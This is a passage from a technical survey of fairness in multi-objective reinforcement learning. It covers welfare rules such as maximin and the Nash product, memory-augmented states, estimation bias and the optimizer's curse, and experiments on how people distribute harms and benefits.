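Maximin has a similar weakness. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) describes two people who repeatedly share a cake and a doughnut. Alice values the cake at 0.2 and the doughnut at 0.5, and Bob values them at 0.3 and 0.5. In each round, the worse-off person gets 0.3 if Alice has the doughnut and 0.2 if Bob has it, so maximin gives Alice the doughnut every time. After ten rounds, she has 5 and he has 3.

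### Why the Bellman equation fails

Standard algorithms rely on the *Bellman equation*, which splits the value of a state into the next reward and the value of what follows:

V(s) = the highest, over all actions a, of the expected value of r(s, a) + γ · V(s′)

The equation leaves out everything that happened before state s, which is harmless if the rule is a sum. Let P be the list of everyone's losses so far and X the list of losses still to come. The expected total is the sum of P plus the expected sum of X. Since no action can change P, the agent can ignore it and minimize the expected sum of X.

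For other rules, the agent has to minimize the expected value of W(P + X), and P can't be separated from X. On the second morning, both paths are clear, whoever lost the day before. If A lost, blocking A again makes the largest total 2, while blocking B makes it 1. If B lost, the reverse is true. The best action therefore depends on who lost the day before, even though the state is the same.

A robot can alternate without memory by following a fixed timetable, but it needs memory when chance affects who loses. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example in which one of two people, chosen by chance, receives a reward of 4, and the agent then decides who gets another 4. Under maximin on totals, an agent that remembers the first result always scores 4, while one that sees only the current state guesses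 wrong half the time and averages 2.

Redesigning the reward for each state and action usually doesn't help. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, identify exactly which multi-objective tasks a single reward of this kind can express, and find that it can't express most of them.

### Adding past losses to the state

The remedy is to make the past part of the present. An *augmented state* contains the ordinary state s, the list L of everyone's losses so far and the time t. If ℓ is the list of losses at the next step, a new version of the Bellman equation holds:

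V(s, L, t) = the lowest, over all actions, of the expected value of V(s′, L + ℓ, t + 1)

At the end of the episode, V equals W(L). In the two-day example, the second morning is now two states. The best action is to block B in the state with losses of (1, 0) and to block A in the state with losses of (0, 1). Both states have a value of 1.

The agent needs to know the time because it may reach the same place with the same losses after different numbers of steps, as *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) derive an extended Bellman equation of this kind in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*.

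The number of possible combinations of losses rises steeply with the number of bystanders. If each person loses 0 or 1 a day, each person's total after 100 days can take 101 values. That gives about 104 million possible combinations of totals for four people and more than 10²⁰ for ten. If exactly one person loses each day, there are 176,851 combinations for four people and about 4 trillion for ten.

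Maximin and minimax loss need slightly less memory than this. Subtracting the same amount from everyone's total doesn't change which action is best, so the agent only has to store the differences between totals. For A and B, that is a single number. Under the Nash product, the same subtraction can change which action is best because it changes the ratio between totals. For example, subtracting 10 from totals of 11 and 12 leaves 1 and 2, which have a much larger ratio.

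The agent must also keep observing everyone's gains or losses after deployment, even if it has stopped learning. Vamplew and Foale note that a robot trained in a laboratory full of sensors may not have those sensors in use. They suggest a *reward model* to predict the rewards it can't observe, but they warn against adding it only after training. In their example, the model would predict 2 for each person after the chance event, which is the correct average but doesn't show who received the 4. The agent would then average only 2. If it could have chosen 3 for each person at the start, an agent trained with the reward model from the beginning would learn to make that choice.

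### Checking fairness along the way

Recipients can end up with equal totals after a long period of unequal treatment. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of delivering 80,000 vaccine doses over four months. One plan sends country A 20,000 doses a month for two months, then does the same for country B. The other sends each country 10,000 a month. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but under the first, B gets none for the first two months.

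They distinguish four schedules for checking the running totals: only at the end (*long-term fairness*), at regular intervals (*periodic fairness*), after every step (*anytime fairness*), or whenever some condition holds, such as the delivery of another million doses (*bounded fairness*). With monthly checks under maximin, the sequential plan scores 0, 0, 20,000 and 40,000, for a total of 60,000. The even plan scores 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000, for a total of 100,000.

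Alamdari and colleagues also prove when a finite memory is enough. A machine with a fixed number of internal states must be able to compute everyone's current standing from the history. Remembering who lost most recently meets this condition, but keeping totals that can grow without limit does not. In practice, fixing the length of episodes avoids this problem.

Their algorithm, *FairQCM*, learns more from each experience by also scoring it under different past losses. Suppose the robot blocks A's path when A has lost 3 and B has lost 1. The physical result would have been the same if A had lost nothing and B had lost 5, so the algorithm can calculate the action's score in that case and learn from it too. They prove that the version that stores values in a table converges to the best policy under standard conditions on learning rates and exploration.

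Two simulations tested a neural-network version. In the first, a shop baked one doughnut per step for 100 steps, and a server chose which of five customers got it. Customers came and went at random, and the doughnut was wasted if the chosen customer was absent. The reward at each step was a version of the logarithm of the Nash product of the customers' doughnut totals so far. In the second, a bank lent to two groups with different credit scores. Its reward fell as the difference in the number of loans each group received grew, and it had to make a profit of at least 10%.

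FairQCM had the highest fairness scores among the learning methods in both simulations. Every method also reached the bank's profit target in the lending test. A network that learned what to remember stopped wasting doughnuts sooner and beat some of the hand-designed memories, so it may be a reasonable choice when nobody knows which losses to record. However, both simulations distributed benefits rather than losses, and neither involved more than five totals.

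### Longer periods and more people

Kumar and Yeoh make the memory smaller by giving old events less weight. At each step, the agent multiplies each person's record by a factor γₚ before adding the new result. If nobody can gain or lose more than 1 per step, no record can exceed 1/(1 − γₚ) in size, however long the agent works. With γₚ = 0.99, the limit is 100, and an event counts half as much after 69 steps. The number of possible combinations of records still grows exponentially with the number of people.

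In the experiment, ten people competed for two items at every step. Two of them usually valued the items more, so an agent that maximized the sum would have kept favoring them. Episodes lasted from 100 to 10,000 steps, and each agent trained for a million steps in total. With a perfect memory, the agent learned fair policies for episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than an agent with no memory. Agents with fading memories learned fair policies at every length. A decay factor of 0.9 was enough for the Nash product, but maximin needed 0.99 because its reward changes less often and gives the agent less to learn from.

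The experiment shows that learning with perfect memory is hard, but it doesn't rule out the approach. A million steps contain only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps, so more training might have helped.

Whether losses should fade is also a moral question. Fading helps newcomers. Without it, if A has already lost 10 when B moves in, a robot that applies minimax loss to totals will block B's path ten days in a row. But fading also erases the record of a serious injury at the same rate as that of an inconvenience, so a designer may want to keep separate records for each.

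Neural networks make larger groups manageable because each extra person adds one input instead of multiplying the size of a table. Kim and colleagues tested AETDICE with 100 objectives on a simulated four-legged robot. Its score was about 28% higher for the sum of the results, and 17% higher for the sum of their logarithms, than the score from imitating the recorded behavior. This is weak evidence that the method would work for 100 separate people, since all the objectives came from the same two measures of movement. Kim and colleagues also show that the agent needs a running record only for objectives to which the designer applies a nonlinear rule.

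When an agent trains from recordings, the recordings must cover different histories as well as different states. In a small gridworld, 30 recordings covered only 24–32% of the possible augmented states. Kim and colleagues copied each recorded step with different past rewards, much as FairQCM does. This raised coverage to 74–79% and closed about 9% of the gap between the recorded behavior and the best policy.

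### Averaging before or after applying the rule

When outcomes are uncertain, the designer must also decide whether to average before or after applying W. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with two people and the geometric mean. One policy flips a coin and gives them (1, 0) or (0, 1). Another always gives them (0.5 − ε, 0.5 − ε), for some small positive ε.

- *Welfare of average returns*: the coin flip gives each person 0.5 on average, so it scores 0.5 and beats the sure option.
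- *Average welfare of returns*: the coin flip scores 0 whichever way it lands, so the sure option wins with 0.5 − ε.

An agent that maximizes the welfare of average returns doesn't need a record of past losses, but its best policy may have to choose actions at random. The designer can search over how often the agent takes each action in each state, as in Park and colleagues' linear program. This is a convex problem if W is concave, as the sum, maximin, the geometric mean and the generalized Gini rule all are, and efficient methods can then solve it in small environments. Park and colleagues' max-min method and Siddique and colleagues' Gini policy gradients both use average returns.

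To maximize the average welfare of returns, the agent needs the record but never has to choose actions at random. Welfare Q-learning takes this approach. The problem is harder in general, as Fan and colleagues proved for the Nash product.

Kim and colleagues used the same fairness rule to train one taxi on average welfare and another on the welfare of averages. Each taxi worked for 50 steps and could serve two groups of passengers. The first taxi served both groups in every episode. The second picked one group at random and served only that group throughout the episode. After three trips for group 1, the first taxi switched to group 2, while the second continued with group 1.

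### Learning in an unknown environment

Standard algorithms can still fail when the rule is applied to average returns. *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that gives 1 to either A or B at every step. Under maximin, the best fixed policy is to choose each with probability 1/2. *Policy iteration*, a standard method, improves a policy by assuming that the agent will return to its current policy after the next step. If the current policy always favors A, favoring B next looks best, so the new policy always favors B. The next update reverses this, and if γ is at least 1/2, the policy switches back and forth forever.

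Giving each person a learning algorithm and letting the algorithms take turns controlling the agent doesn't work either. If a third action gives A and B 2/3 each, it is the best choice under maximin, but neither algorithm would try it often enough to establish that.

Cousins and colleagues designed an algorithm called *E4* (Equitable Explicit Explore Exploit) for such problems:

1. In an unfamiliar state, take whichever action the agent has tried least.
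2. After enough trials of every action there, mark the state as known and add the results to a model of the environment.
3. In a known state, head for unfamiliar states if the agent has a reasonable chance of reaching one within a fixed number of steps.
4. Otherwise, calculate the policy with the highest welfare in the model and use it.

They prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm selects in step 4 is close to the best available, and the number of exploratory actions stays below a limit that grows only logarithmically with the number of people. With 100 states, going from 4 people to 1,000 leaves the required number of trials per action almost unchanged, because most of the trials are needed to learn where each action leads, which doesn't depend on the number of people. In *Joint Optimization of Concave Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Agarwal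 and Aggarwal prove a bound for a policy-gradient method, but their bound grows with the fourth power of the number of people, so ten times as many people raise it 10,000-fold.

The guarantee for E4 requires that a small error in anyone's value cause only a proportionally small error in the score. Maximin and the generalized Gini rule satisfy this, but the geometric mean doesn't. If one person's value is 100 and the other's rises from 0 to 0.01, the geometric mean jumps from 0 to 1. E4 also keeps a separate entry for every state, and the bound on how much it explores grows with the square of the number of states. Cousins and colleagues warn that exploratory actions can harm some groups unfairly. For example, a robot that blocks A's path to learn how much A minds causes A a loss in the process.

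### Setting up the training

A designer can make these choices in the following order:

1. *Choose where to apply the rule.* Use the final state if bystanders arrive after the agent has finished, and totals if they are present while it works. Applying the rule step by step is safe for the sum. For totals, decide how often to check them and whether each episode must be fair or only the average.
2. *Augment the state.* If each episode must be fair, add everyone's running losses and the time. Use only measurements that will be available after deployment, and consider letting old losses fade if the agent will work for a long time.
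3. *Pick the algorithm.* Any standard one will do for a final-state penalty, provided that α₂F stays above the threshold for finishing. For totals, choose one designed for average returns or for average welfare, depending on step 1.
4. *Log each person's losses at every step.* A reviewer can then recalculate the result under any other rule.

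## Allowing for errors in the estimated losses

The logged losses for each person are estimates. The robot can't directly observe how much C minds a dirty worktop, so it relies on a value function learned from limited data. Its values will usually be somewhat too high or too low. The same errors affect the choice of plan differently under each rule.

Suppose each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. The errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within σ of the true value. Suppose also, for now, that the errors for different bystanders are independent.

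### From errors in values to errors in scores

Under the sum rule, estimates that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. The error in the average loss has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so it shrinks as the number of bystanders, n, grows. It can still be large enough to reverse the ranking of similar plans. If σ is 2, each plan's total has an error of about 4, while the true totals of Plans 1 and 4 differ by only 1. If the errors are also independent between plans, the agent ranks Plan 4 above Plan 1 about 43% of the time.

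Maximin uses the lowest estimate, which is more likely to have a negative error. If four bystanders all have a true level of 10 and σ is 2, the lowest of the four estimates averages about 7.9. The table shows how this changes with the number of bystanders when everyone's true level is the same. The Gini weights fall in equal steps, such as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Bystanders | Typical error of the average | Gini score too low by | Lowest level too low by |
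|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50σ | 0.34σ | 1.03σ |
| 10 | 0.32σ | 0.46σ | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 0.10σ | 0.55σ | 2.51σ |

Adding people makes the average more accurate and the minimum less accurate. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use Jensen's inequality to derive the bias of a maximum. Because the maximum is convex, the highest of several noisy estimates is on average at least as high as the highest true value. The inequality is reversed for concave functions, which include the minimum, the Gini score and the logarithm. Concavity makes these rules favor equality, but it also means that noise lowers their scores on average. The sum is linear and has no such bias.

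Under the Nash product, an error in a person's estimated V affects the score more when that person is worse off. The slope of ln V is 1/V, so a small error of σ in V becomes an error of about σ/V in the logarithm. With σ = 2, that is 0.125 for someone at 16 and 0.5 for someone at 4. Under Plan 2, D is at 4 and the others are at 16, so D accounts for about 84% of the variance in the score. If someone's true level is 2, about 16% of estimates fall below zero, where the logarithm is undefined.

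### Why even plans look worse than they are

The next table applies σ = 2 to the running example. It compares each plan's true score with the average of its estimated scores.

| | Largest loss: true | Estimated | Lowest level: true | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 14 | 14.0 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Plan 2 | 4 | 6.1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Plan 3 | 6 | 7.7 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Plan 4 | 5 | 6.4 | 7 | 7.0 |

Everyone loses 4 under Plan 2, but the largest of the four estimated losses averages 6.1, so under minimax loss an even loss of 4 looks about as bad as a single loss of 6. With 100 bystanders, it looks as bad as a single loss of 9. Under Plan 1, C's loss of 14 is so far above the others that errors of this size almost never change who has the largest loss. Minimax loss therefore overstates losses the most for plans that spread them evenly, which are the plans it is meant to favor. Plan 2 still comes first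 on average, but its lead over Plan 4 falls from 1 point to less than half a point.

Maximin on levels has little bias here because one person is usually well below the rest. The exception is Plan 1, where C and D are only 2 points apart.

Errors are often shared, for example if the designer has underestimated how much mess bothers anyone. If the errors of any two bystanders have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average is:

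σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With ρ = 0.25, this never falls below 0.5σ, however many bystanders there are. For 100 people, it is 0.51σ instead of 0.10σ. Shared errors reduce the minimum's bias, because the shared part shifts everyone's estimate by the same amount and can't make one person look worse off than another. For 100 people, the bias falls from 2.51σ to 2.17σ.

An error can also be the same under every plan. If the agent always underestimates D's loss by 3, the sum still ranks the plans correctly, because every total is too low by 3. Maximin may rank them incorrectly, because the error can change who seems worst off.

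### The optimizer's curse

Choosing among plans adds a bias of its own. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the option with the best estimate tends to disappoint, even if every estimate is correct on average. The argument takes three steps:

1. Let μᵢ be plan i's true score and Vᵢ its estimated score. The agent chooses the plan with the highest V.
2. That V is at least as high as the estimate for the plan that is truly best. On average, it is therefore at least as high as the best true score.
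3. The chosen plan's true score can't be higher than the best true score. So on average, the winning estimate is at least as high as the true score of the plan it belongs to.

Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with three options that all have a true value of 0 and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who picks that option is disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about 2. It shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than the paper first reported, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures after learning of an error in the simulation. With true values one standard deviation apart, the corrected average disappointment is 0.54 instead of 0.22, and the decision-maker picks the best of the three options 73% of the time.

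Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the winning bid averaged $10.01.

For the four plans under the sum rule, with an independent error of 4 in each total, the winning estimate averages 56.7. The plan the agent chooses has an average true total of 52.9, so the disappointment is 3.8. Berman and colleagues show that such a gap always has two parts. Here, the winning estimate averages 2.7 above the best plan's true total of 54, and the chosen plan's true total averages 1.1 below it.

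Under maximin, the agent picks the plan with the highest estimated minimum. Each estimated minimum is too low on average, but picking the highest adds an upward bias. If every plan leaves four bystanders at the same level, the chosen plan's estimate is on average 0.33σ too low with four plans to choose from, almost exactly right with ten, and 0.58σ too high with a hundred. An accurate forecast of the lowest level is therefore weak evidence that the value functions are accurate. Training searches through far more than a hundred policies, so the estimate will probably be too high, although similar policies share many of their errors and so count as fewer separate plans.

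### The bystander the agent knows least about

So far the errors have been the same size for everyone, but the agent may have watched A, B and C for months and met D only twice. Suppose A, B and C are truly at 10 and D is at 11. The error is 1 for each of A, B and C, and 4 for D. Although D is the best off, D's estimate is the lowest about a third of the time. If D's error were also 1, this would happen only 7% of the time.

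Maximin then protects D from a loss that exists only in the model, which leaves A, B and C worse off. On other occasions, the agent overestimates D's level by just as much and neglects D when D needs help. The sum rule also includes the error in D's estimate, but it doesn't give D extra weight for having a low estimate.

*Decision System Engineering* describes the same pattern in hiring. An employer who hires everyone above a certain raw score takes too many people from the group whose scores are less reliable, including worse candidates. An employer who allows for this unreliability makes the opposite adjustment. A reviewer can compare how often each bystander is ranked worst off with how much data the agent has on them. If the bystander with the least data is almost always ranked worst off, the designer should collect more data on them before trusting the ranking.

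### How much experience each rule needs

Errors shrink as an agent gains experience. *Regret* measures how much score the agent misses while learning. It is the gap between the best policy's score and that of the policy the agent used, added up over all episodes.

*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* proves bounds on regret for three rules. In the table, n is the number of people, S the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and T the number of episodes. The bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

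| Rule | Regret of the paper's algorithm is at most | No algorithm can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | H²S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Generalized Gini | H²S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Nash product | nHⁿ⁺¹S√(AT) | n(H/2)ⁿ√(SAT) |

Every bound grows with √T, so the bound on average regret per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The number of people appears as an exponent in the bound for the Nash product, which seems to rule out the product for large groups, but it doesn't appear in the bounds for the minimum and the Gini rule.

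Most of that exponential growth comes from the scale of the score. With ten steps and four people, the Nash bound is 4,000 times the bound for the minimum. But each person's value can be as high as 10, so the product can reach 10,000, while the minimum can't exceed 10. As a share of the highest possible score, the Nash bound is only four times as large.

The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, with a reward between 0 and 1 for each person at each step. The main analysis also assumes that the agent knows everyone's rewards and only has to learn where its actions lead, though an appendix extends the Nash bound to unknown rewards. The proofs don't cover systematic mistakes, such as a reward function that omits D's allergy. The algorithm is also *optimistic*, meaning that it plans as if its actions will turn out as well as the evidence allows. It therefore tries unfamiliar actions,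 which creates the same risk to bystanders as E4's exploration.

Other work finds smaller bounds in simpler settings. *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret* (2022) studies a repeated choice among K actions with values between 0 and 1. It bounds the regret for the Nash product at about √(KT) + n²K, which has no exponential term.

The geometric mean ranks policies in the same way as the product but is harder to learn, because it is steep near zero and the product isn't. This steepness also excludes it from E4's guarantee. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo, 2024) proves that the geometric mean's regret over T rounds with n people grows as T^((n−1)/n), and that no algorithm can improve this exponent. Halving the average regret therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds with four people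 and about 1,000 times as many with ten.

Much of the difficulty goes away if nobody's value can get close to zero. Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that see rewards that are noisy but correct on average. They assume that everyone's value is always at least some positive number ε. Their bound for the sum of logarithms grows with a power of the number of people instead of exponentially, but it is also proportional to 1/ε, so lowering ε from 1 to 0.01 makes it a hundred times as large. They caution that this bound isn't comparable with the one for the product, because a gap in logarithms differs from a gap in products.

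Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, reach a similar result for agents that learn from a fixed set of human comparisons. If all values stay above a positive minimum, the sum, the minimum and the geometric mean have the same error rate. That rate depends on the person or group with the fewest comparisons, so plenty of data on A doesn't make up for a lack of data on D.

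### Remedies and their costs

The table shows how several remedies change the average estimate of the largest loss, again with σ = 2. The results for Plan 2 show whether a remedy removes the bias against even plans, and those for Plan 1 show whether the estimate still reflects a heavy loss to one person.

| Remedy | Plan 2 (truly 4) | Plan 1 (truly 14) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 14.0 |
| Average five independent models | 4.9 | 14.0 |
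| Find the worst-hit person with one set of data and measure the loss with another | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| Shrink each loss toward the group's average | 4.0 | 13.0 |
| Add one standard deviation to each loss | 8.1 | 16.0 |
| Average the two largest losses | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| Use one model for all four bystanders | 4.0 | 3.5 |

**Averaging the estimates from several models**, which together are called an *ensemble*, reduces only the errors that the models don't share. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, the estimate for Plan 2 is 5.6 instead of 4.9, and the designer still has to run five rounds of training. Agreement among the models is also weak evidence that they are right. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which no policy has any true benefit, but the fitted models predict gains of similar size.

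**Using separate data** to find the worst-off person and to measure their loss removes the bias, because an error that makes someone look worst off doesn't carry over to the second estimate. But each estimate uses only half the data, and the method understates the largest loss when the agent picks the wrong person. Berman and colleagues tested a version called cross-fitting in simulated experiments with competing treatments. It gave the least biased estimates when the treatments were similar, while uncorrected estimates did best when one treatment was clearly better. Uncorrected estimates also worked best when the aim was only to choose the best treatment. The treatments in these simulations were all equally noisy, but plans in a shared kitchen may not be.

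**Shrinkage** allows for unequal noise. If m is the group's average, τ² the variance of the true values within the group and σ² the variance of the error, then:

adjusted value = m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m)

Suppose the group's average level is 10 and τ is 4. C's estimated level is 7 with an error of 1, and D's is 6 with an error of 4. C's adjusted level is 7.2 and D's is 8, so C now appears worse off. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse follows the same principle by combining each estimate with a *prior*, a description of which values were plausible beforehand.

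A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows how allowing for errors can improve a choice. One box is accurately labeled as holding 50 coins. Nine others each hold 45 coins, but their labels are very noisy, and the highest is 60. The best choice is therefore the box labeled 50.

Shrinkage can harm people who really are unusual. If D really is at 2, shrinkage moves an estimate of 2 to 6, and the agent may overlook the person who most needs protection. The table also relies on the designer knowing the group's average and spread, which are hard to infer from four noisy numbers. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that selection makes such methods especially sensitive to the choice of prior. They reduce this sensitivity by adjusting the shrinkage for each experiment. In a longer version of the work,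 Mudd and colleagues (2026) report that the method reduced bias more than existing ones in simulations and at Meta.

**Confidence bounds** have the opposite effect on D. A cautious agent subtracts a margin from each estimated level, with a larger margin for people it knows less about. If A and D both have estimates of 10, with standard deviations of 1 and 4, subtracting one standard deviation leaves A at 9 and D at 6. D then gets priority only because the agent knows less about D. This makes sense if D might suffer a serious injury that nobody would notice in time. If the possible loss is an inconvenience, shrinkage is better, since it doesn't impose losses on the others just because the agent is uncertain about D.

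**Averaging the worst few losses** reduces the influence of any single error, but it also dilutes a heavy loss to one person. Even if the estimates were exact, C's loss of 14 under Plan 1 would count as 7, only one more than Plan 3's score of 6.

**Pooling similar people** gives each shared model more data but erases the differences between the people who share it. In the last row of the table, C's loss of 14 becomes an average loss of 3.5 for everyone. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, half the people value three options at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half at 0, ½ and 1. The pooled comparisons show no preference for any option, so the system may pick one that leaves half the people with nothing, although the middle option would give everyone ½.

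Zhong and colleagues also simulated 24 parties in three groups with different preferences. They compared fully pooled models, separate models for each party, and a joint model that shared features across parties but weighted them separately for each one, as Mukherjee and colleagues' model did. The joint model came closest to the best Nash welfare at every sample size, from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. The separate models improved with more data, but the pooled models stayed far from the best Nash welfare because no single set of preferences could describe all three groups. However, the simulation was built with common features, which favors the joint model.

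## Comparing the rules with people's judgments

A designer who could estimate bystanders' losses perfectly would still have to choose a rule for combining them. Experiments can show which rule comes closest to the choices people make when dividing losses among others.

### Taking meals from children

Hsu, Anen and Quartz (2008), in *The Right and the Good*, asked 26 adults to make decisions about real donations to an orphanage in Uganda. In each of 18 trials, three children started with 24 meals each. Participants could take meals from one child or from the other two, and the second option removed the same number of meals in total or slightly more. In one trial, participants could take 23 meals from one child or 13 from each of the other two, and 46% chose to split the loss. When the second option was instead to take 21 meals from one child and 5 from another, only 38% chose it. In both trials,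 a majority put the whole loss on one child, as the sum rule would.

*Justice in the brain*, a University of Illinois press release about the experiment, nevertheless reports that participants "overwhelmingly" preferred equity to efficiency. The two accounts may refer to different trials. Splitting the loss meant losing 3 extra meals in the two trials above, but only 1 extra meal in a third of the trials and none in another third.

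Hsu and colleagues fitted a model in which a participant weighs the total number of meals against the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1:

score = total meals − α × Gini coefficient

For the whole group, α was 6.95. In the worked examples, the Gini coefficient of the losses is 2/3 when one of the three children bears the whole loss and 1/3 when two share it equally. Under the model, an equal split therefore justifies up to 6.95 × 1/3, or about 2.3, extra lost meals. Minimax loss would split the loss in all 18 trials.

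### Dividing seconds of pain

Zoh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, found a stronger preference for spreading harm. They recruited 68 people through a university website in South Korea. Participants first spent 20 seconds in a cold-pressor test, a painful procedure using water at 4 °C. They then chose 150 times between a longer test for one stranger and a shorter test for each of three or four strangers, such as 100 seconds for one person or 60 seconds each for four. Participants were told that one of their choices might be carried out, though none was.

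Participants spread the pain in 59% of their choices, which added about 68 seconds to the total on average. They did so more often when spreading was the default, meaning it would happen if they pressed no button.

The model that best predicted their choices combined minimax loss with the sum, putting a weight of 0.95 on the longest time any one person received and 0.05 on the total. It also included an allowance, averaging about 10 seconds, for how much more the single person could reasonably bear than each member of the group. With these averages, the model would spare one person 100 seconds by giving four people up to about 79 seconds each. The limit would be 25 seconds each under the sum rule and just under 100 under minimax loss.

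People differed more than the weight of 0.95 suggests, since 41% of choices went the other way and the allowance varied widely between individuals. Zoh and colleagues also caution that funding and the pandemic limited their sample and that moral judgments may differ in other countries.

### Dividing gains

People also prioritize the person who gets the least when they divide money. Ueshima and Kameda (2021), in *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?*, had 36 students in Tokyo make 48 choices about payments to three strangers. One option always had the larger total, and the other had a higher minimum and less inequality. The students chose the second option more often.

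Helping the poorest usually also reduces inequality, so Ueshima and Kameda compared two models. The model that weighed the minimum against the total explained the choices better than the one that weighed the variance against the total. When students chose the option with the smaller total, the difference in the minimum also had more influence on their mouse paths, starting about half a second after the options appeared. This suggests that people who reject an unequal division mostly want to help the person at the bottom. If so, they would have little reason to approve of a robot that destroyed A's food to bring A closer to D.

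People can pay attention to the worst-off without supporting maximin. Ueshima and Kameda describe an earlier experiment by Kameda and colleagues (2016) in which participants, even those who usually chose the largest total, paid most attention to the lowest payment before choosing. *Economics of the community mechanism* adds that people's choices for others closely matched their choices between lotteries for themselves. Those who protected the poorest recipient also tended to avoid the worst outcome for themselves, so caution about risk may explain some of their apparent concern for fairness.

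The reason someone is badly off matters too. *Judgments of Distributive Justice* describes surveys in which respondents decided how to divide 12 grapefruit justly between two people who differed in their needs, beliefs or tastes. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) used problems of this type to test several rules, including maximin and the sum. Most respondents compensated for a difference in needs, but far fewer did so for a difference in tastes. A value function does not distinguish needs from tastes. D's level of 8 could reflect an injured hand or a liking for elaborate meals, and every rule in the running example would treat these cases alike.

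### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In the experiments on meals, pain and money, the person choosing had nothing to gain or lose. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, studied people who would be affected by their own choice, with 2,508 participants across five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of different quality, and chose a principle for an AI assistant. One principle was to help those with the poorest fields, and the other was to work in the best fields and collect as many trees as possible.

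Some participants knew which field they had. Others chose behind a *veil of ignorance*, before learning their position. The odds of choosing to help the worst-off were higher behind the veil than among participants who knew their field: 2.6 times as high in the second study, with 890 participants, and 2.2 times as high in the third, in which 891 people played the harvest as a live game.

Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off and benefited from it would now do better under the other principle. Among these participants, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their original choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position.

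In one variation, participants behind the veil were still more likely to help the worst-off when they knew that the other players were bots, although no other person could benefit. In another, the principles were called "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of being described in words, and the veil had no significant effect. That study had only 235 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

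These studies are the closest to a designer's problem because participants chose a rule for an AI system instead of a single outcome. But the assistant distributed benefits rather than losses, and participants had only two principles to choose from. Weidinger and colleagues suggest also testing a rule that combines a guaranteed minimum with maximization, since Frohlich and colleagues found support for such hybrids in earlier experiments on income.

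In the kitchen example, the hybrid rule would exclude any plan that leaves someone below a floor and pick the remaining plan with the highest sum. A floor of 6 selects Plan 1, a floor of 7 selects Plan 4, and a floor of 8 selects Plan 3.

### Floors in impact space

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, turn this hybrid into a method for training AI models. They consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two options, and they assume that each person's preferences are a set of weights on the options' features. They then calculate the model's effect on each person in three steps:

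1. For each choice, take the difference between the two options on every feature.
2. Multiply it by the probability that the model takes the first option, minus 1/2, and average over all choices. The resulting list of numbers is the model's *impact*.
3. Multiply each number by the weight a person gives that feature, and add up the results. This is the person's welfare compared with a model that flips a coin.

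Suppose a food charity's model always faces the same choice, in which the first recipient is 2 points needier but 1 point farther away. If the model picks the first recipient 90% of the time, its impact relative to a coin flip is (0.9 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.8 points of need and (0.9 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.4 points of distance. Someone with weights of 1 on need and −1 on distance has a welfare of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Someone with weights of 1 and −3 has a welfare of 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and would be better off with the coin flip.

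The possible impacts form a convex solid with flat sides, and each point inside it corresponds to one setting of the model's parameters. Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the point's coordinates, so finding the impact with the highest total welfare is a linear program. Requiring that nobody's welfare fall below a floor only cuts off part of the solid, and the problem stays linear.

Wojtowicz and colleagues call this *harm-bounded alignment*. They prove that the solution also maximizes a weighted sum in which person n's weight rises from wₙ to wₙ + ηₙ. The extra weight ηₙ is zero for anyone above their floor. A small increase in n's floor lowers the highest possible total by ηₙ times that increase.

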